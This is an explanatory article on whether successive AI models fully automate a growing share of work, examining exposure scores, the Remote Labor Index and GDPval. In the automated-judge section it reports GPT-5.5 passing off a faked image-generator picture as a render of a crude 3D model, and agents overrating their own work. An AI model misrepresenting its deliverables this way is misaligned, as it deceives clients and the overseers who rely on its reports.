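# Whether each generation of AI models can fully automate a larger share of tasks

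## What it means for a model to automate a task, and which share is counted

Large language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can then write, answer questions, produce code and, with the right software, operate a computer. Developers replace them often, sometimes within months. Forecasters want to know how much human work each new model can do without help, and whether that amount grows with each release. The usual method is to give a fixed set of work tasks to one model after another and report the share each completes. These shares vary widely. In October 2025, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best AI system tested completed 2.5% of freelance projects. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reported a success rate of about 70% for leading models from the same months on written tasks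 that take a person an hour and a half. The tasks and standards were very different, though the models were about the same age.

In this literature, a task is whatever unit of work a study counts. Many studies take their tasks from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks occupations down into short statements of what workers do. One entry for computer systems engineers reads "Monitor system operation to detect potential problems." Mazeika and colleagues instead count whole commissions, with a median of 11.5 hours of professional work. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence of steps that firms bundle into tasks and then into jobs, so where a task begins and ends is partly a business decision. The size of the unit affects the share counted as automated. A model that can do nine of a project's ten tasks scores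 90% if they are counted separately, but zero if the whole project counts as one task.

### Three outcomes

Full automation means that someone uses the model's output without editing or reworking it. Output that falls short of this may still save the worker time after a human revises it, or it may be so poor that the worker redoes the task. Mertens and colleagues make this distinction in their rating scale, which has bands for output that is not useful, useful with edits, and usable as is.

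It can be hard to distinguish a draft that needs edits from one that has failed. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a writer at the research group asked Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, to draft a newsletter article from survey results. Two rounds of feedback, with about forty comments, fixed some faults and introduced others. The resulting draft was readable, but the writer preferred to start over because fixing so many small errors would have taken more work than writing the article. The draft failed by the writer's standard, which was output good enough to use in practice, though a grader who only skimmed it might have rated it "useful with edits".

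The shares of tasks with these outcomes add up to 100%, so a gain in one must come out of the others, though not necessarily evenly. Suppose a model completes 20% of tasks outright, needs human edits on 30% and fails on 50%. Its successor completes 25% outright, needs edits on 55% and fails on 20%, so failure has more than halved while full automation has risen only five points. The next release completes 55% outright, needs edits on 25% and still fails on 20%, so full automation has more than doubled while failure has not changed. Anyone who tracks only one of these two shares will misjudge one of the steps. Many studies report only two categories and count everything short of full automation as failure. Mertens and colleagues calculate their failure rate as one minus the success rate, so it includes answers that workers found helpful after some editing.

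### The share as a weighted average

Write pᵢ for the probability that a model's output on task i meets the standard, and wᵢ for the weight of that task, with the weights adding up to one. The automated share is then

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

If the tasks, the weights and the standard stay fixed, S changes only when the p's do. But S can fall even as the models improve if the researchers swap in harder tasks between releases.

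Measuring the share of tasks a model can automate requires choosing which tasks to include, what standard the output must meet, who judges it and what weights to apply. The standard alone can change the result substantially. Workers who rated answers for Mertens and colleagues found 60% of them at least minimally sufficient without edits, but only 27% better than an average worker's. The choice of judge is less visible, but it also differs between studies. Mazeika and colleagues ask trained evaluators to judge as a reasonable client would, while Epoch AI's writer judged work that would have gone to the writer's own readers.

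The value of p can also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a working loop. Researchers rarely test a model without one. Mazeika and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on the same 240 projects in two scaffolds, and it automated 1.7% of them with one and 0.8% with the other. The difference is about two projects, too few to conclude much about either scaffold, but it is as large as many of the differences between rival models in the same test.

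A made-up example shows the effect of weights. An office has ten tasks that together take 40 hours and cost $2,000.

| Tasks | Hours each | Pay each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 short notices | 1 | $25 | Used as delivered |
| 1 long transcription | 6 | $100 | Used as delivered |
| 3 client reports | 4 | $200 | Needs edits |
| 2 engineering designs | 9 | $600 | Fails |

The model automates five of the ten tasks, or 50%. Those five take 10 of the 40 hours, or 25%, and pay $200 of the $2,000, or 10%. The trend also depends on how the tasks are weighted. If the next model can also do one of the engineering designs, the automated share rises 10 percentage points by task, 22.5 by hours and 30 by pay.

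The share of work a model automates can depend on whether projects are counted equally or weighted by pay. In a test by Mazeika and colleagues, the best system, an agent called Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, about 1.2%. xAI's Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 (2.1% against 1.7%) but earned less ($858 against $1,180). Grok 4's lead by count was a single project, so the reversal is better evidence about the effect of weighting than about the two models.

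For a whole occupation, the natural way to weight tasks is by the hours workers spend on them, but O\*NET does not record hours directly. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) estimates them from workers' answers about how often they do each task. Other researchers it cites weight tasks by whether O\*NET lists them as core or supplemental, or have asked a language model to guess how long each task takes.

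### Generations, and the scale for comparing them

"Each generation" can mean a single developer's successive releases, such as one numbered GPT model and the next. It can also mean the best model available in each successive period, whoever made it, which researchers call the frontier. Mertens and colleagues use the frontier to estimate the speed of progress. A single developer's series may stall or dip when the developer releases a successor that is cheaper but no better. On a fixed test where older models remain available, the frontier can stall but not fall, because the previous best model still counts. Frontier scores also slightly overstate what models can do, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck, and this effect grows as researchers test more models in a period.

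Percentages are an awkward scale for either series, because a rise from 2% to 4% doubles what a model can do, while a rise from 50% to 52% may be noise. Researchers therefore often use log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −3.9 at 2%. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds, which raises 2% to 3.9%, 50% to 67% and 90% to 95%, so steady progress in log-odds looks slow in percentage points near 0%, fast around 50% and slow again near 100%. Mertens and colleagues find that the log-odds of success are 0.27 lower for a task ten times as long. That is a drop of about 6.6 percentage points for a model at 60%, and would be about 1.5 points for a model at 95%.

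### Exposure scores

The most widely cited figures on AI and work come from judgments about task descriptions, not from testing models on the tasks. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) had human annotators and OpenAI's GPT-4 read O\*NET task descriptions and judge whether access to a language model would cut the time a person needs by at least half, at equal quality. Researchers call a task that passes this test "exposed". About 15% of US worker tasks passed with a language model alone, and between 47% and 56% passed once the raters allowed for software built on top of one. By design, the definition covers both tasks where the technology assists the worker and tasks where it replaces the worker. A task therefore counts as exposed even if it is not automated and a person still spends 45% of the old time checking and correcting the work.

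Estimates depend heavily on how much credit they give for software that does not exist yet. Mouchel and colleagues score a task 1 if a standalone system would halve its time, 0 if nothing would, and somewhere in between if the gain depends on further integration or on image understanding. Since 2023, the convention has been to score these intermediate tasks one half. When they recomputed the 2023 scores, raising that credit from zero to one increased the number of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 from 5.5 million to 74.1 million. They argue that no data can settle the right credit, because the question is how much unrealised potential should count today.

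*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication in which three newer models applied the 2023 rubric and assigned average exposure scores that differed 3.6-fold. If the model doing the rating changes with each generation, a rise in exposure scores may reflect the change of rater more than a change in what models can do.

Exposure scores have the advantage of covering more kinds of work than tests do. Eloundou and colleagues could rate more than 19,000 tasks across the whole economy, whereas a test can only include tasks that someone can give a model and then grade. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, had to leave out work that involves talking to the client or being part of a team. Lund and colleagues treat exposure scores as a signal of where to look, which seems about right, but we need to measure success on actual tasks to tell whether models complete more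 of them from one release to the next.

### Why forecasters want the number

Economists who model AI and growth need the automated share as an input. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI investment and the economy, uses computing power to calculate the fraction of tasks AI can perform and, separately, how much work AI can supply on each. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), the share is a single number between 0 and 1, called the "automation frontier". In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) built a historical series for the United States by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call heroic. In their preliminary accounts, which depend on this series, freezing the set of automated tasks at its 1950 state would have removed 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output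 per combined unit of labour and capital) in US private business up to 2023.

How much a larger share is worth depends on the tasks that remain. Jones and Tonetti assume that tasks complement one another, so that plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. In a simple version of their production function, total output is

Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Yₙ),

where Yᵢ is the output of task i. Unlimited machine output on a task only deletes its term from the sum. With ten equal tasks and unchanged human work on the rest, deleting five terms doubles Y and deleting nine multiplies it by ten, so most of the gain arrives with the last few tasks. Stronger complementarity shrinks all of these gains. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth speeds up only once automation has reached the vast majority of these "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects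 of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports one of Jones's illustrative calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%.

A share measured on a test cannot be used directly in these economic models, because their share covers the whole economy, including physical work. In some of them, it counts only the tasks that machines actually perform, rather than all the tasks they could perform. Even a perfect measurement would not settle the debate over AI's economic effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI is improving.

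### Tasks and jobs

The automated share of an occupation's tasks is an unreliable measure of how much of the job has gone. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay in Alex Imas's newsletter, says the standard approach takes a weighted average over tasks and assumes that the effect on the job rises linearly with it. The essay argues that this assumption is almost certainly wrong. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, from the Economic Innovation Group, similarly objects that once some tasks disappear, the others may expand or change character, and new ones may appear. Mertens and colleagues point out that wages may rise or fall depending on how much expertise the automated tasks required.

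Epoch AI's writer gives the example of podcast interviews, which staff there prepare for by drafting questions in advance. If a model gets better at drafting the questions, someone still has to understand them and ask good follow-ups during the interview, and that becomes the part of the job that limits the result.

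## The Remote Labor Index: freelance projects a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI systems can fully automate whole freelance projects. An AI system gets the brief and files that a freelancer worked from, and evaluators decide whether a client would have accepted the result. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, released the test in October 2025 and have since run newer models on the same 240 projects. The best score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% by July 2026, a rise far too large to be chance. But the testers also gave the models better software, more time and more money during that period, so better models may account for only part of the rise.

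### Choosing the projects

Mazeika and colleagues hired 358 freelancers through the online freelance marketplace Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of a past job. The freelancers had done an average of 89 previous jobs each. The team collected 550 projects from them and rejected most, usually because the materials were incomplete or the project broke one of the rules below. It then added a few dozen from other sources, mainly digital work found online whose creators gave permission.

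Each project consists of a written brief, the client's files and the professional's finished work. One project is to make 3D models and five short product videos of a pair of earbuds from photographs. Another is to build a small web game in which falling objects merge. The team published ten projects and keeps the other 230 private so that developers cannot train models on them.

The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the means to 28.9 hours and $633. The longest took 450 hours, and the most expensive cost $22,500. The freelancers reported these figures themselves, and some of the prices are estimates of what redoing the work would cost. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, notes that reported hours correlate closely with pay, which suggests that they are fairly realistic.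 Longer projects do not seem to be harder for AI, since success rates on this test do not fall as human hours rise.

The selection rules excluded much freelance work. Besides jobs that involve colleagues or conversation with the client, the team dropped jobs that need physical labour or access to the client's live systems. It also dropped work that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking, software that a web-based viewer cannot display, and, for privacy reasons, most legal work. The remaining projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and lean heavily towards video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio and architecture. Brand and Burnham point out that models are generally weaker at this kind of work than at text, so low scores were to be expected.

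Mazeika and colleagues also left out content writing and related categories, because AI systems could already do many of those projects and including them would have provided little information. This makes sense for a test meant to detect progress, but it lowers the scores and makes their proportional growth look faster. Suppose writing had made up a tenth of the test and every agent had passed all of it. The best score would then have doubled, from about 12% to 24%, instead of rising sixfold as it did in the published series. The gain in percentage points would have been almost the same.

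### The judgement

Evaluators read the brief, look at the professional's work and compare the AI's work with it on a three-point scale. A 1 means a reasonable client would reject the AI's work. A 2 means the client would accept it and it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work does. A 3 means the client would accept it and it is better overall than the professional's. Evaluators must forgive small flaws in the AI's work if the professional's work has similar ones. The automation rate is the share of projects that at least two of the three evaluators rate 2 or 3.

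The team chose an overall judgement of each project over a checklist, because work could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. Overall judgements were also quick, taking evaluators an average of 11.4 minutes out of the 20 allowed, partly because they could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they could agree on a borderline case, because almost all the work they saw was bad. Two evaluators who each passed 2% of projects at random would agree about 96% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the AI's work improved.

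The team's own audits are more reassuring. Its members rechecked all the AI work that evaluators had passed. Two of them also regraded work from 50 random projects and found no wrong rejections, which puts the rate of such errors below 5.8% with 95% confidence. That bound is still loose when scores are this close to zero. An error rate of 5.8% would mean about 14 wrongly rejected projects out of 240, more than twice the number the best agent passed.

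### Four metrics

The automation rate is the main metric, and Mazeika and colleagues define three others. One is dollars earned, the total price of the projects that an agent passes. Manus, the best agent in the original test, did worse on this metric than on the automation rate because the six projects it passed had an average price of about $290, less than half the mean for all projects.

The Remote Labor Index uses Elo, a rating system from chess, to measure progress even when agents' attempts fail. Evaluators see two agents' attempts at the same project and choose the one closer to being acceptable, or the better one if both are acceptable. The human professionals' rating is fixed at 1,000, and a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one that evaluators will prefer the higher-rated agent's attempt. In October 2025 Manus had 509 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had 411, so evaluators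 would prefer Manus's attempt at odds of about 1.8 to 1, even though both agents failed nearly every project. These comparisons are harder than judging whether a single attempt is acceptable. Evaluators agreed on 57% of them, compared with 33% expected by chance, although they directly contradicted each other on only 6%.

The fourth metric, "autoflation", is the fall in the cost of the whole set of projects if a buyer always takes the cheapest acceptable version, human or AI:

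autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable costs) / (sum of the human costs).

If an agent can do one of two $200 jobs for $5, the pair costs $205 instead of $400, and autoflation is 49%. Since a success by any agent counts, autoflation can rise but not fall as the team tests more agents. It measures what buyers could save overall, and is a poor guide to whether a particular model improves on the last.

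### Why the 2025 agents failed

Mazeika and colleagues grouped the evaluators' written reasons from about 400 evaluations. A piece of work could have several faults, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Fault | Share of AI deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

Some of these faults were crude. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Others drew childish pictures out of basic shapes, or showed a house whose appearance changed from one image to the next. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

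Between 36% and 53% of deliverables were incomplete or had broken files, depending on how much the two groups overlap. An agent could have caught many of these faults by opening its own files and comparing them with the brief. Mazeika and colleagues likewise attribute many of the failures to agents' inability to check and correct their work. Better software around the model should fix such faults more easily than it would fix poor design, which matters for interpreting the later scores.

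### The scores, and how far chance could explain them

Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists each system's automation rate without a confidence interval. Each rate corresponds to a whole number of projects out of 240 (2.5% is six projects), so the intervals can be calculated. The intervals below use Wilson's method, which remains accurate when the counts are small.

| System | Automation rate | Projects passed | 95% interval |
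|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.83% | 2 | 0.2–3.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.25% | 3 | 0.4–3.6% |
| GPT-5 | 1.67% | 4 | 0.7–4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.08% | 5 | 0.9–4.8% |
| Manus (original) | 2.50% | 6 | 1.1–5.4% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 2.50% | 6 | 1.1–5.4% |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.92% | 7 | 1.4–5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 | 2.0–7.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | 2.3–7.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 | 3.8–10.1% |
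| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 | 5.5–12.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 11.8–21.0% |

In the table, each model passed more projects than its predecessor from the same developer. Anthropic's Claude models passed 5, 9, 10, 20 and 38 projects, OpenAI's GPT models 4, 6 and 15, and Google's Gemini models 2 and 3. This is mild evidence that each generation improves, though two of the seven increases are only a single project.

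Scores follow release dates less closely across developers. Gemini 3 Pro scored below several older systems, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* cites this as evidence that progress does not neatly follow release dates. That may be true, but Gemini 3 Pro was only one project behind GPT-5 and three behind the original Manus, and gaps that small could easily be luck.

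The gaps between successive leaders are also uncertain. Treating each pair of scores as independent gives these intervals:

| Comparison | Gap in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Manus to Opus 4.6 | 1.7 | −1.5 to 4.9 |
| Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 | 4.2 | −0.1 to 8.5 |
| GPT-5.5 to Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | −2.6 to 6.7 |
| Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 | 7.5 | 1.7 to 13.3 |
| Original Manus to Fable 5 | 13.3 | 8.3 to 18.4 |

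Fable 5 is clearly better than every earlier model. The relevant interval, for the gap between it and Opus 4.8, excludes zero, although the two models' individual intervals overlap slightly. The early leaders are too close together to rank, and the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 is not quite clear.

Comparing results project by project would settle some of these cases, since every system attempts the same work. If Opus 4.8 passed all ten projects that Opus 4.6 passed, plus ten more, a split that lopsided would arise by chance only about 0.2% of the time. If their successes overlapped only as much as expected by chance, the figure would be about 9%, and the published totals are consistent with both possibilities.

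Whether progress seems to be accelerating also depends on the scale. In percentage points, the gains grow from 1.7 between Manus and Opus 4.6 to 4.2 and then 7.5. In log-odds, they are 0.53, 0.74 and 0.73, so Fable 5's gain is about as large as the one before it. The intervals are too wide to be confident in either pattern.

The sixfold rise from Manus to Fable 5 took about a year. Mazeika and colleagues produced nearly all of Manus's original work in June 2025, and Fable 5 came out in June 2026. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety update that introduced the three newest models, gives a shorter period, with more than fourfold growth in under eight months.

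### Two figures for Fable 5

Early reports, including *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%. The figures differ because the test was interrupted. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government cited national security and barred non-citizens from using it. Anthropic had no way to tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

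The Decoder reports that evaluators could judge only 218 of the 240 projects before the restriction. Fable 5 passed 35 of these, or 16.1%. If it had failed all 22 remaining projects, its pass rate would have been 14.6%. By 29 July, the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) gave 15.8%, which corresponds to 38 of 240. That implies Fable 5 passed three of the last 22, close to its pass rate on the first 218.

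Scores have probably risen since. In October 2026, IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reported that the best OpenAI and Anthropic models produce passable work on about a fifth of the projects. A fifth would be 48 projects, ten more than Fable 5, but a difference of ten could be due to chance.

### How much of the rise comes from the models

The first tests probably understated what models could do. Brand and Burnham report that models had one hour per project and that much of the relevant software was not installed. Money was less of a constraint, since Mazeika and colleagues spent an average of $2.34 per attempt and no model reached the $30 cap.

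The team then installed more software and extended the time limit considerably. According to Brand and Burnham, it made both changes before testing Opus 4.5, which passed nine projects, compared with five for Sonnet 4.5 in the original test. The newer model and better environment together added four projects, so a lack of time and software was probably not the main factor limiting the 2025 models.

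The setup changed much more for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety now runs OpenAI's models in Codex CLI and Anthropic's in Claude Code, the companies' own coding tools. It also lets the models see the screen, click and type. Each agent has a Linux desktop with over 30 professional programs, a powerful graphics processor when it needs one, and up to 24 hours to work. The budget cap is $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5.

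A second AI agent also acts as a critic. It opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety found this especially useful because agents left alone tend to overrate their own work. The critic targets the missing pieces and broken files that caused so many projects to fail in 2025, so it could well have raised older models' scores too, but the update includes no older model rerun with a critic.

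The cleanest comparison available is between Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which ran in the same scaffold with the same critic and time limit. Fable 5 passed 18 more projects, over half of the 32-project rise since the original Manus. It is reasonable to attribute most of those 18 to the model, though chance alone means the true difference could be anywhere from about 4 to 32.

The models' different budgets complicate this comparison a little. The Center for AI Safety gave Fable 5 three times as much money as Opus 4.8 because it costs more per token (the small unit of text that developers charge for), and most of its projects would otherwise have reached the spending cap. If Fable 5's price per token was less than three times that of Opus 4.8, it could also do more work on each project.

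The other 14 projects are the gain from the original Manus to Opus 4.8. Both the model and the setup changed between the two, so nobody can tell from the published results how much each contributed. There may be no single correct split, because a critic's advice only helps a model that is good enough to act on it.

Running Opus 4.6 in the new setup and Fable 5 in the old one would show how the two effects combine. At $50 a project, the Opus run would cost at most $12,000 and take perhaps 140 hours of evaluators' time at the 2025 pace. That seems like little money and time for such a widely quoted measure of AI progress.

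A business deciding whether to buy AI work has less reason to care about this split, because it would get the model and tools together, and the best available combination has clearly improved. It would care about the cost, which the automation rate doesn't measure. Fable 5's $150 cap is three quarters of the median project's price, so some of its successes may have saved the buyer very little.

### The automated judge

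Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace it. The judge opens both pieces of work in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The testers calibrated it on four earlier systems (Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max), adjusting a single threshold until it passed about the same share of work as the human evaluators had, 3.3%. They then applied it to two models that weren't used in the calibration.

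| System | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold and Opus 4.8's more than twofold. Its scores showed the rate rising from 3% to nearly 19%, while human evaluations showed a rise from 3.3% to 8.3%.

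This happens because a pass rate mixes two kinds of pass. Let p be the share of work that is truly acceptable, s the share of acceptable work that the judge passes, and f the share of unacceptable work that it passes by mistake. Then

measured rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f.

The judge's false-pass rate, f, was higher for the newer models. If the human verdicts are correct, the judge wrongly passed at most about 3% of the earlier systems' bad work, but at least 12% of GPT-5.5's and at least 11% of Opus 4.8's. A constant f would inflate every generation's measured rate by nearly the same amount and barely affect the trend. But because most of the work is still unacceptable, even a small rise in f adds many false passes. The measured rate could therefore rise from one model to the next without any change in p, if the new model's failures merely looked better.

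For example, when GPT-5.5 was asked for a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it, it made a crude, untextured model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture. To catch this, a judge must open the 3D file and inspect the geometry. According to the Center for AI Safety, the AI judge failed because it shares the weaknesses of the agents it grades, and current agents are worst at operating professional software. The critic may have made the problem worse, because if agents revise their work until one AI system approves it, another is probably more likely to approve it too, whether or not a client would.

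Human evaluators could also wrongly pass more work as the failures become more polished. Brand and Burnham could not tell what keeps evaluators from judging on superficial qualities, other than an instruction to think like a reasonable client. The evaluators' error is probably much smaller than the automated judge's, because people can open the files and the 2025 training warned them about common AI faults. If evaluators wrongly passed 2% of Fable 5's unacceptable work, about four of its 38 successes would be false.

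## GDPval: office work compared with an expert's

GDPval is OpenAI's test of how well AI models do the work of professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors. A model receives a written request, usually with files attached, and produces a document, spreadsheet, presentation or other piece of work. An expert from the same occupation then compares it with a human professional's version without knowing which is which. The main result is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which the expert rates the model's work at least as good as the professional's. It rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o, a model from spring 2024, to 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Models have clearly improved at these tasks, but the rate doesn't measure the share they can fully automate.

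### Choosing and writing the tasks

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose the occupations for *GDPval* from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector they picked the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. They had GPT-4o label every O\*NET task as digital or not, and an occupation counted as mostly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists pharmacists, private detectives and supervisors of police officers among them. These workers also do a good deal of work away from a computer, which GDPval doesn't cover.

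Professionals with an average of 14 years in their fields wrote GDPval's tasks from their own work. OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. Futurism's *PhD-Level Liar* mentions tasks such as a financial analyst's survey of competitors in last-mile delivery, a nurse's assessment of skin lesion images and an estate agent's sales brochure.

The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and each task went through an average of five human reviews. The first scores came from a "gold" subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation, so each occupation counts equally whatever its share of employment or pay. The median gold task takes a professional five hours and is worth about $175 at the occupation's median wage. OpenAI published the prompts and reference files for this subset, so developers could since have trained models on them. That is much harder to do with the freelance projects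 because most of them are private.

About two thirds of the tasks come with at least one reference file, in formats ranging from spreadsheets and slides to audio, video and engineering drawings. The instructions are more complete than many real requests, and expert graders rated 89% of the gold tasks as well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, removing hints about where to find data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the context. GDPval doesn't count the time someone in an office would spend supplying that context.

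The model also gets one attempt and cannot ask questions or respond to feedback. OpenAI left out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people.

### How experts compare the work

The grader reads the request and reference files, then ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work. A comparison takes over an hour on average, while a judgement on the freelance test takes about 11 minutes. For the first results, Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on every task and had three experts grade each output, for a total of nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model.

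The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The researchers removed model names from filenames but left the style and content alone.

Experts often disagreed about which version was better. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a preference for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human as 0. They measured agreement between two graders as one minus the difference between their scores, so a win and a tie count as half agreement. Human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. Two graders who each picked GPT-5's work at random 39% of the time would agree on about 52% of comparisons, so 71% is well above chance but low enough that personal taste could have affected many judgments.

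OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, which is close to how often the experts agreed with each other, but it agreed less often on work by capable OpenAI models. OpenAI links this to earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. If the bias grows with each release, it would distort the trend across models as well as their individual scores. OpenAI doesn't treat the grader as a replacement for experts.

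### Scores from one model to the next

OpenAI ran all the evaluations in the table, including those of its competitors' models. The scores come from the original paper and three OpenAI launch announcements: *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), *Introducing GPT‑5.4* and *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). The share of ties is the win-or-tie rate minus the share of wins.

| Model | Score published | Win or tie | Wins | Ties |
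|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Autumn 2025 | 12.5% | – | – |
| o3 | Autumn 2025 | 35.2% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Autumn 2025 | 47.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | December 2025 | 38.8% | 35.5% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% | 49.8% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 74.1% | 60.0% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% | – | – |
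| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | – | – |

The largest jump, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, probably overstates the improvement. More than half of the 32-point rise came from ties, whose share grew sixfold. Ties should become more common as a model's work approaches the professional's, but not nearly that much. If differences in quality follow a bell curve and graders call a tie whenever the difference is below a fixed threshold, GPT-5's results imply that a model exactly as good as the professionals would tie only about 3.5% of the time. Either the graders became more willing to call ties, or the differences in quality became much less varied. OpenAI also published a score without ties, which rose from 37.1% to 61.0%. That 24-point gain is still large, and it is a safer measure of the progress between these two models.

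It isn't clear how the split changed after that. A chart description in The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro* puts GPT-5.4's wins at 70.8%, which would mean 12.2% ties. But it also puts ties at 69.2%, and the two can't add up to more than 100%, so neither figure is very reliable.

The gains are small by the end of the series, with GPT-5.5 scoring 1.9 points above GPT-5.4. If OpenAI still collected 1,980 comparisons per model and all were independent, the 95% interval for this gap would run from −0.4 to 4.2 points. The true interval is probably wider, since comparisons on the same task tend to have the same result. The more expensive Pro versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both scored slightly below the standard ones, which also suggests that differences of a point or two mean little.

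The models didn't all work under the same conditions. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.2 had tools that GPT-5 lacked, and the company ran GPT-5.4 at a slightly higher reasoning setting than GPT-5.2. Instructions can also affect the results. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. This raised the share of runs in which it inspected its files from 15% to 97%, and raised its win rate by about five points. A five-point difference could account for much of the gap between some neighbouring models in the table, but not for the rise from 12.5% to 84.9%.

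### Why experts preferred the human's work

Patwardhan and colleagues categorized the graders' written explanations of their choices for four models. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lost most often for failing to follow instructions. Gemini and Grok often failed to deliver promised files or to use the reference data. GPT-5 had the fewest problems with instructions and lost mainly on formatting. Before the researchers changed its prompt, more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares.

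Appearance also helps to explain why Claude Opus 4.1 beat GPT-5. Claude did better on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, while GPT-5 did better on plain text and was more accurate. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that PDF, Excel and "other" formats make up over 80% of the deliverables, which favours a model that formats its work well. Clients may care about formatting too, but some formatting defects take minutes to fix, while a wrong calculation can make the whole document useless.

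A loss can mean anything from a slightly weaker report to dangerous advice, so the researchers had other experts rate GPT-5's losses again for severity. A rating of "catastrophic" meant the work was harmful or dangerously wrong, for example because it gave the wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud.

| Second rating of GPT-5's losses | Share of losses | Share of all outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, but worse than the human's | about 48% | about 29% |
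| Bad and unfit for use | about 26% | about 16% |
| Catastrophic | about 3% | about 2% |
| Better than the human's | about 23% | about 14% |

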